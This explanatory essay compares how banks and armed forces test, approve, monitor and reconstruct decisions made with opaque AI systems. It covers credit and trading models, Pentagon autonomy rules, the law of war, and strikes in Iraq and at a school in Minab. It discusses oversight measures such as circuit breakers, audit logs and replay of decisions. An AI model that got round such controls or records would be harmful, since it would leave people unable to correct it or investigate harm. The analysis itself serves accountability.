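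The gap could matter most when the two kinds of system are used together. Suppose a language model estimates an applicant's regular income from her bank statements, and a credit network uses that estimate. The guidance covers the network. If the language model mistakes a one-off gift for salary, the network may work as validated and still approve a loan she cannot repay. A careful validator would test the two systems together, but the guidance does not clearly call for this.

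The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that the 2011 framework suited statistical models and was slowing the careful use of language models, but objects that regulators removed it without replacing it. Examiners will still ask a bank how it tests its AI agents and who is accountable for them. The article is persuasive on this, though the freedom may be useful for a few years while banks find out which tests work. The American Bankers Association welcomed the new guidance for leaving room for innovation.

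### British and European requirements

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) published principles on model risk for banks in 2023. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, a lack of explainability counts towards a model's complexity, which is one factor in its risk rating. Higher-risk models are checked more often and more intensively. A model's users must also learn its merits and limitations, and some models need an independent review.

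In the European Union, the strictest requirements apply to models that banks use to calculate their capital. One requires the results to be plausible and intuitive. Two Dutch authorities have pointed out that an AI model can fail this test and still estimate losses better than a traditional model. The European Banking Authority has advised banks to avoid unnecessary complexity and to balance performance against explainability. Banks can therefore still use neural networks, but they have to justify them. Even if a bank supervisor accepts a model, applicants who are refused have a right to reasons under the laws described earlier.

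Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that, under many of these rules, the models that are hardest to explain face the most pressure for explanation. An opaque model in an important role gets a high risk rating, which brings stricter requirements for documentation and understanding.

### The case for accepting less explainability

A paper published by the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements proposes exceptions to the normal standard of explainability. A supervisor could let a bank use a complex model that falls short of the standard if the shortfall is limited, the model performs clearly and significantly better than simpler ones, and the bank adds safeguards. The bank would have to demonstrate the better performance in a variety of scenarios with substantially different inputs.

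The safeguards include closer monitoring and frequent tests, some by outsiders, of whether the model gives consistent results. They also include better control of data, more human oversight and circuit breakers that stop the model in extreme conditions, like the live limits discussed earlier. If a failure could endanger the bank or its customers, the bank must be ready to stop using the model quickly.

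For capital calculations, the paper suggests allowing such models only for some types of loan, or setting a higher floor. Under the Basel III agreement, a bank's own models may not reduce its total risk-weighted assets (its assets adjusted for risk, which determine its capital requirement) below 72.5% of what the standard method gives. If the standard method gives £10 billion and the bank's network gives £6 billion, the bank has to use at least £7.25 billion, or £8.5 billion with a floor of 85%. A higher floor limits the harm if the network is wrong but reduces the bank's reward for building a better one.

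The argument for exceptions is that a ban also does harm. If a network predicts defaults better, a bank that is not allowed to use it will make more bad loans and refuse more good customers. This is a sound reason not to make explainability an absolute requirement, but the conditions for an exception are harder to meet than they appear.

First, the bank has to show that the network is clearly better. In a joint report cited in the paper, Canada's bank supervisor and the Global Risk Institute doubt that complex models always predict more accurately, and Rudin's comparisons with readable credit models support that doubt. With 1,000 test loans, a gap of one percentage point could easily be due to chance. Even a large gap on past data may disappear under conditions absent from those data.

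The safeguards also work better for some decisions than for others. A circuit breaker suits a trading model, whose losses appear within seconds. A borrower may take 18 months to default, so a lender may make bad loans for 18 months before noticing that its network is failing. Stopping a model quickly also requires a replacement that staff still know how to use. Human oversight may also be a poor substitute for explainability, because professional fraud analysts became less accurate when they saw a model's score.

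The supervisors' original objection to opaque models also still applies. In 2001 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, wrote that a "black box" gives no confidence in a bank's estimates if the bank's own staff do not understand it. Good test results partly answer this objection, but a bank's board cannot tell from them whether next year will resemble the test.

### Models that banks only partly understand

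In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because they relied on models from outside suppliers. A supplier may refuse to disclose its code or training data. Under SR 26-2, a bank should still examine the design, development data and performance of a model it buys, and keep checking the model's results.

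Supervisors disagree about what to do when the bank cannot get this information. The American guidance of 2011 suggested relying more on sensitivity tests and comparisons with other models. Japan's regulator accepts validation based on the best information available, but the central bank of the United Arab Emirates considers a purchased model unfit for purpose if the bank does not fully understand it. Read strictly, that rule would exclude every large language model, since even their developers understand them only in part. But it also gives a bank a strong argument when it asks a supplier for documents.

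A bank can test a supplier's credit model on its own past customers, but the supplier may have trained the model on the same people's credit records. The test would then make the model look better than it is. The bank can avoid this problem by testing on loans made after the supplier finished training. It can also run the same set of, say, 5,000 cases through the model every week. If the scores of 300 change, the supplier has probably altered the model, and the bank must test it again.

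### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The main American policy on testing autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. According to AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, the directive sets requirements for testing and for people's ability to intervene if a weapon behaves in unintended ways. The tests must show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. If the system later changes, for instance by learning from new data, testers must examine it again.

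Under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before the weapon enters service. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review if there is an urgent military need. The 2023 version of the directive added a flowchart to show officials which weapons need the review and a working group to support it, but Breaking Defense reported that it imposed no major new limits. A Pentagon official told the same outlet that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) described how little the Pentagon has disclosed about the reviews, so outsiders cannot judge how strict they are.

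If a person selects a weapon's targets, the weapon counts as semi-autonomous and usually does not go through the senior review. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, reports that some weapons capable of acting fully autonomously are in service as semi-autonomous ones. Maven, which recommends targets to officers, probably falls outside the review as well. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain of software from detection to attack as a weapon system in its own right. That could bring the recommendations under the testing rules, which makes sense if officers approve most of them.

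On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after. The deadline passed on 3 September, and by late October there appeared to be no public sign that the Pentagon had issued the new version. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the memorandum also calls for AI that is reliable and controllable, and makes commanders at every level personally accountable. A commander who receives neither an explanation of a system's outputs nor its test results can do little to meet that duty.

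Other policy has changed ahead of the update. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an April 2026 targeting doctrine in which AI would start actions and people would monitor them. The doctrine acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide those guidelines. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

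### Weapons reviews and tests in practice

Lawyers also review new weapons. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its member states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy. A reviewer asks, among other things, whether users can direct the weapon at a specific military target. She can judge a shell by how far it tends to land from its aim point, but to judge a weapon guided by a neural network, she needs error rates for the places and seasons in which the army will use it. Tests in a desert are of little use for predicting its errors in a city. States do not have to publish their reviews. It is also disputed whether software that only recommends targets counts as a weapon.

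KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The GAO surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets. Six said their teams had found risks in using the system in operation. Four said the project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use.

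Ten projects are too few to represent 300, and some were at an early stage. Besides, a good test should find risks. The three answers about monitoring are more worrying, because a test before use cannot show how a system performs after the enemy has adapted to it. The office that teaches the principles had permission to hire ten people in 2023, but by February 2026 it had filled only three posts.

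The Pentagon is trying to speed up approvals. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth signed a memorandum on defences against drones. Under it, legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days once the reviewers have the information they need. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that officials should also reuse earlier test results and give interim approval where testing points to a low or manageable risk. Reusing results saves time and is reasonable if the earlier tests covered the same conditions, but results from an open desert base would be poor evidence for an airport surrounded by houses.

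### Whether the law of war requires reasons

Scott Sullivan argues in a Lieber Institute commentary that test results cannot replace explanations, because three rules of the law of war depend on a commander's own judgment.

The rule of distinction requires a commander to tell military targets from civilians. Sullivan accepts that AI may do this more accurately than people when the target is, say, a tank. Civilians who take part in the fighting, and so lose their protection for a time, are harder to identify. Taking part has no agreed definition, and an American naval handbook calls for an honest determination based on all the relevant facts available. A commander cannot honestly weigh facts that the system used but did not show her.

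The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The value of destroying a bridge may change within hours, for example if the enemy retreats by another road. Canada's standard is an honest and reasonable expectation that the attack will contribute to its purpose, and Germany has stated that abstract calculations of military advantage are impossible. If a network weighed civilian harm against military advantage and returned only "proportionate", the commander could not tell what value it had put on the bridge.

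The rule on precautions requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target and to take constant care to spare civilians. Sullivan argues that a commander who doesn't know what information led the system to recommend a target can hardly verify it.

Defenders of opaque systems can reply that commanders already rely on things they cannot explain. A soldier who follows an explosives-detection dog does not know how it recognises the smell, but he knows how often it has been right. If a network has made fewer mistakes than human analysts in realistic tests, using it may protect civilians better than using an interpretable system that makes more. Pentagon officials increasingly emphasise performance in this way. In a letter of 19 October 2026 about autonomous systems, quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, they wrote that competitions,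 exercises and performance in combat would determine which systems the Pentagon expands.

The reply is strong for questions with a factual answer, but even for those questions a low error rate is not enough. Suppose a network correctly classifies 99% of tanks and 99% of other vehicles.

| Place | Tanks | Other vehicles | Tanks labelled "tank" | Others labelled "tank" | Share of labels that are wrong |
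|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armoured column | 900 | 100 | 891 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Town | 20 | 980 | About 20 | About 10 | 33% |

The commander could reasonably rely on the label in the column, but in the town a third of the vehicles labelled as tanks are something else. She needs to know the test results and the kind of place she is looking at, and she still needs a second source for a single vehicle. The ICRC similarly accepts such systems as aids, but considers it unlikely that relying on one system's output alone would satisfy the duty to assess all the available information.

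Performance testing is a much weaker answer for judgments of proportionality. Two reasonable commanders may disagree about whether a bridge is worth the expected deaths of five civilians, so testers have no agreed answers to score a network against. They can test a narrower output, such as an estimate of how many people are in a building, where someone has counted them. A commander could then use that estimate to judge proportionality herself, which meets much of Sullivan's objection if she has time to do it. The objection does not support his prediction that the rush to adopt opaque systems will inevitably lead to catastrophe, since a system that nobody can explain may still make few mistakes.

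### Who can refuse approval

Banks and armed forces use similar tests, but banks usually have better evidence and more independent people to judge it.

| | Banks | Armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes | Frauds after weeks, defaults after months or years; none for refused applicants | Many from exercises; often uncertain after real strikes |
| Independent testers | Validators separate from the developers, and outside supervisors | Mostly test offices and lawyers in the same department |
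| Adversaries | Constant in fraud, weaker in lending | Constant |
| Who can refuse | The bank's risk managers; supervisors for capital models | Senior officials, legal reviewers and commanders |

Lenders have less of an advantage in observing outcomes than it seems, because they never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid. If a lender's network wrongly refuses an entire group, there will be no repayment records from that group to reveal the mistake. But the lender can approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and see how many repay. An army cannot run such an experiment with strikes, so it depends on exercises, careful investigation of past attacks and the records kept for investigators.

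Few people outside the armed forces can stop a military system. Congress can legislate, and Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons. A supplier can also refuse to sell. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded with what the same article calls unprecedented coercive actions. NSPM-11 now tells agencies to write contracts that prevent suppliers from disabling critical systems without federal approval. This requirement has a good argument behind it, since no army wants a company to switch off its software during a battle, but it leaves the decision with the department that wants to use the system.

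Paperwork rules also influence the outcome. Under the memorandum on drone defences, an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force. According to the St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, officials must also treat delay as an operational risk. Drones attack bases, so people can die because of a delay. But if refusing takes more work than approving, a tired official with incomplete test results has a reason to approve. A bank's validator faces similar pressure when a profitable product is waiting, though a supervisor from outside the bank may later ask her why she approved it.

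## Reconstructing a decision afterwards

Tests before approval miss some faults, so investigators sometimes have to work out why a particular decision went wrong. They can spend weeks on a judgment that took an officer 20 seconds, and they can rerun the same model on the same inputs. How much they learn depends mostly on what the bank or the army saved at the time.

### What to save

The table shows a complete record, with invented entries for a system that scores people for links to an armed group.

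| Record | Example |
|---|---|
| Inputs as the model received them | 40 phone contacts and two addresses, with sources and dates |
| Model version | Fingerprint of the file of weights |
| Settings | Threshold of 0.75; random seed 1482 |
| Output and confidence | Score of 0.88, marked as a suspect |
| What the officer saw | Copy of the screen: name, score, one photograph |
| How long she saw it | 20 seconds |
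| What she did | Opened no source reports; approved at 14:03:22 |

To reconstruct a decision, an investigator needs a copy of the inputs from the moment it was made. If someone corrects a wrong address the next day, an investigator who looks it up in the live database will think the model had the right one. A fingerprint of the model is a short code calculated from the file of weights, and it changes if anyone alters a single weight. It proves which version ran, but somebody still has to keep a copy of that version.

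The record can leave out the network's activations, because anyone with the exact weights and inputs can recompute them later, for example to draw an attribution graph. At two kilobytes each, records of 10 million payments a day take up just 20 gigabytes. A single drone filming all day at five megabits per second produces 54 gigabytes, so an army has more reason to keep only the images the model used.

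### Replaying with one input changed

Suppose investigators suspect that the system marked a man because he used a phone that once belonged to a fighter. They first replay the case unchanged. If the replay does not reproduce the original score of 0.88, the record is incomplete or wrong, and further replays would prove little. If it does, they can remove the link to the phone and replay the case again.

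| Replay | Score | Marked? |
|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 0.88 | Yes |
| Without the phone | 0.81 | Yes |
| Without a shared address | 0.79 | Yes |
| Without either | 0.34 | No |

Either link was enough to get the man marked, so an investigator who removed only the phone would wrongly conclude that it made no difference. She has to remove both links to see their effect. With 20 suspicious inputs, there are 190 pairs to try. A computer can easily do this afterwards, but it would not be feasible during the original decision.

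At the score of 0.34 from the last replay, the man would never have reached the officer. But if removing a link had lowered his score only to 0.76, he would still have been on her list, and no replay can show whether she would have approved him at that score. The log records that his file was open for 20 seconds, but not whether she read it. If she approved 300 other files in a row at the same pace, she probably checked very little, although all 300 might have been sound.

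### What breaks a replay

Vendors update and withdraw models, so a bank that rents one may find that the version it used to approve a loan is unavailable when the borrower defaults 18 months later. The bank can avoid this by requiring the vendor to keep old versions or deposit copies with a third party. The Pentagon's change of language models in Maven creates the same problem for any inquiry into earlier strikes.

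Language models usually choose their words partly at random. A saved random seed makes the choices repeatable in principle, but many services do not let customers set one, and even a fixed seed may not be enough, because rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. A computer that keeps about 16 digits calculates $(10^{16}+1)-10^{16}$ as 0, but $(10^{16}-10^{16})+1$ as 1. Processors that divide a sum among many units may add the parts in a different order each time, and a tiny difference can change which word the model chooses and so the rest of the text. Investigators can instead run the case many times. If a model flags a building in 70 of 100 replays with a certain report and in 20 of 100 without it, the report clearly matters, but investigators still cannot say that it caused the original output.

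Decisions based on live data feeds are hard to reconstruct because new values overwrite old ones. Reconstruction is even harder when a decision passes through a chain of systems. For example, a classifier labels an image, a database adds an address, a language model summarises the file and a fourth program ranks it. If each system keeps a usable record of 90% of cases, independently of the others, all four records will be usable in only about 66% of cases. The records also need a common case number so that they can be matched.

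### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Neural networks were not yet common in trading, and the program at the centre of the official account followed a rule that anyone could read. According to the joint report by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a large investor started selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. The investor's program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price.

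If the market traded 100,000 contracts in a minute, the program would try to sell 9,000 in the next. When fast traders passed contracts back and forth among themselves, volume rose, so the program sold faster even though few new buyers had arrived. In one 14-second period, high-frequency firms traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. At 2:45:28 the futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

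The report on the crash appeared on 30 September 2010, 147 days later. Regulators had to combine records from many exchanges and firms, whose formats and clocks differed. The cause remained in dispute after the report was published. The program had sold only about 35,000 contracts by the time the price stopped falling, and sold the rest during the recovery. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader whom the report had not mentioned, with placing large orders that he intended to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year.

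Investigators would have learned less from a replay here than in the case of the phone. They could rerun the selling program with a price limit, but other traders would then have seen different orders and reacted differently. To test a cause in a market, investigators would also have to simulate the other traders' programs.

### Trading records today

The crash led the SEC to require a consolidated audit trail, which follows each order in American shares and options from its origin to its execution or cancellation, including any changes. In the EU, high-frequency firms must record every order, with a code for the algorithm responsible, and keep the records for five years. EU firms that use algorithms must also record each material change to their trading software, including what changed, when, and who made and approved the change.

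High-frequency firms in the EU must keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of universal time. Since races between trading programs typically last 5 to 10 microseconds, two firms' own records may not show whose program acted first. The exchange's log can show whose message arrived first, because it uses a single clock.

None of these duties requires a firm to save a model's internal state. A supervisor could learn that algorithm 17 sent an order at a certain microsecond and that the firm had retrained it the night before, but not what inputs the network had received or what its weights were. She might recover many of the inputs, because market prices are widely archived, but she could not replay the decision without the old weights.

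In the US, Regulation B requires lenders to keep an applicant's file, including the information they used to evaluate her, for 25 months after notifying her of the decision. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems, such as those for credit scoring, to log events automatically, and their users to keep the logs for at least six months. Six months is long enough if an applicant complains promptly, but many loans that default do so later than that.

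### The 2024 strikes in Iraq

Critics of military AI often repeat that the United States could not tell whether it had used AI in strikes in Iraq in 2024. The claim comes from *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (10 March 2026), a joint investigation by Airwars and The Independent. On the night of 2–3 February 2024, American forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that month that computer vision from Project Maven had helped find the targets. One strike hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing metres away. The military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally.

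Central Command first told the investigation that a comprehensive internal inquiry had found no indication of AI at any point in the targeting process. It then said it had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. The second answer concerned a single strike, but in April Hehir (2026) described it more broadly, writing in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that the Pentagon had said it was not possible to determine whether it had used AI in strikes that killed civilians in Iraq. The original statement does not show that the military could never check, because a record might have existed that the spokesperson could not find or was not allowed to discuss.

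Even read narrowly, the statement is damaging, because a file with no mention of AI is weak evidence that AI wasn't used if nobody had to mention it. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found that they did not investigate the technology used to choose targets. It also reports that Maven's accuracy can drop below 30% in deserts like those of western Iraq, so whether AI was used could well have mattered.

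A line in each strike file naming the software and its version would have answered the question. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of Maven, has since created a standard notice for AI-generated intelligence products. The notice will help later inquiries only if it stays with a location when an analyst copies that location into a target list.

### The strike on a school in Minab

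On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* cites Iranian state media's figure of 168 dead, most of them children. In March, The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) reported at least 175 deaths. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a later article on the Pentagon's investigation, gives more than 150, including at least 123 children.

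The Pentagon's preliminary finding was that American forces had carried out the attack, unnamed officials told The Intercept within two weeks. The Pentagon has not published its full investigation, and the public knows about it mainly from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg and CNN.

These officials said the building had once been part of a military compound. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports their account alongside commercial satellite images. By 2017, walls and entrances separated the school from the compound, and images from 2018 showed a football pitch and play markings. In 2019, an American analyst noted changes at the site in a digital intelligence system, but that system was not connected to the main database for developing targets. Staff reviewed the building again in later years without updating the database.

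A UN fact-finding mission reached harsher conclusions in September. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission found the United States had acted on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, without adequately verifying it. The mission considered this reckless and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The US government rejected the report. The mission's explanation differs from that of an outdated database entry, but they could both be true if officers believed that a commander was inside a military building. The target file should show the reason for which they approved the strike.

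The allegations about AI mostly concern how people used it. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* adds that Maven helped staff complete much of the target review in minutes rather than hours.

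CNN's sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials bypassed them for "expediency" (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026)). This differs from the earlier account, in which staff waited for a warning that never came. The sources may have been describing different programs. A log of which alerts appeared, and who dismissed them, could resolve the discrepancy.

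*How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (The New Indian Express) points out that the reporting does not establish that an AI system chose the school. It is also unclear whether a neural network classified or ranked the building, which version ran, and how long anyone looked at the result. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data programs were to blame.

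If the database entry was the main error, a faithful explanation of the model's output might not have exposed it. An officer could have read that the system proposed the building because the database listed it as a military facility, which would have been true. The date of that entry would have helped her more. Investigators with a complete record could now replay the case with the analyst's 2019 note added, to see whether the software would have dropped or flagged the target. The replay would not show whether staff with only minutes for each target would have heeded the flag.

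### The Inspector General's review

No member of the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the school before the attack, according to the officials who spoke to Bloomberg. The department had been dismantling those teams for a year. In a review dated 13 May, its internal watchdog, DoD OIG (2026), examined a 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm and respond to it better. The plan contained 133 actions under 11 objectives, due by the end of September 2025. By February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four. Work then stalled, and the Pentagon had not fully achieved any objective by the deadline. The Joint Staff disputes this and counts one as complete.

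One of the losses was a database the Army had been building to store reports of civilian harm in a standard form. It was due to be ready for first use on 1 October 2025, but the Army stopped funding it. The Intercept (2026) links the funding cut to a statement by the commander of the Iran war that the military had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The database would have given investigators one place to compare such reports with strike records, though it would not by itself have proved what a missile hit.

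The plan also required the Joint Staff to standardise the words that intelligence and operations staff use for levels of certainty. The watchdog concluded that the Joint Staff's work did not meet the plan's intent, but the Joint Staff wanted that conclusion deleted. Without common terms, an investigator who finds "probable" in a log cannot be sure how confident the writer was.

The Defense Department's Office of Inspector General warned that the Pentagon may fail to comply with a civilian-harm policy that federal law requires. It recommended that the under secretary for policy make a plan to ensure compliance, but he did not agree that he needed one, and the recommendation remains unresolved. Just Security, a legal website, questions the office's political independence because the administration dismissed the previous inspector general. That concern matters less here because the review criticized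 the department. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that the criticism may lead to a partial restoration of the program.

### Who can demand the records, and when

Several parties outside a financial firm have legal power over it. Financial supervisors can order the firm to hand over its trading records, and courts can do so in a lawsuit. Refused loan applicants in the EU have a right to an explanation.

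The records of a strike belong to the organisation that carried it out. Commanders and the inspector general can examine them, but both work within the department. Congress can compel disclosure by passing a law or issuing a subpoena, but the minority party usually lacks the votes for either. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that Democratic senators asked on 13 July for the Minab findings to be released within a week. As members of the minority party, they could not compel the release. The UN mission and the families in Minab could not force the United States to hand over anything either.

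A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the Minab report to a committee within 30 days of completing it, which leaves the Pentagon in control of the date. Officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months and that senior staff wanted to hold it until after the November elections. But the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing.

| Event | Detailed official account | Time taken |
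|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, 2010 | Public joint report | 147 days |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Public SEC order | About 14 months |
| Iranian drone strike on US troops in Kuwait, March 2026 | Briefings for families; report not public | About 8½ months |
| Minab, February 2026 | None public by mid-October | More than 7 months |

CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike after criticism* reports the Kuwait case. The Army took that long to investigate even though the six dead were its own soldiers, so slowness alone does not prove that the Pentagon is hiding something about Minab. Financial regulators are not always faster, but in both cases they published findings that other firms could use.

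An organisation can learn from an error before it publishes anything. A bank usually hears of a fraud within weeks because the customer complains. Some Pentagon staff reportedly knew within hours that American missiles had hit the school in Minab. Palantir has since added tools to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with them says they have already found anomalies. Outsiders would need the records of the Minab strike to judge whether these tools would have caught the error.
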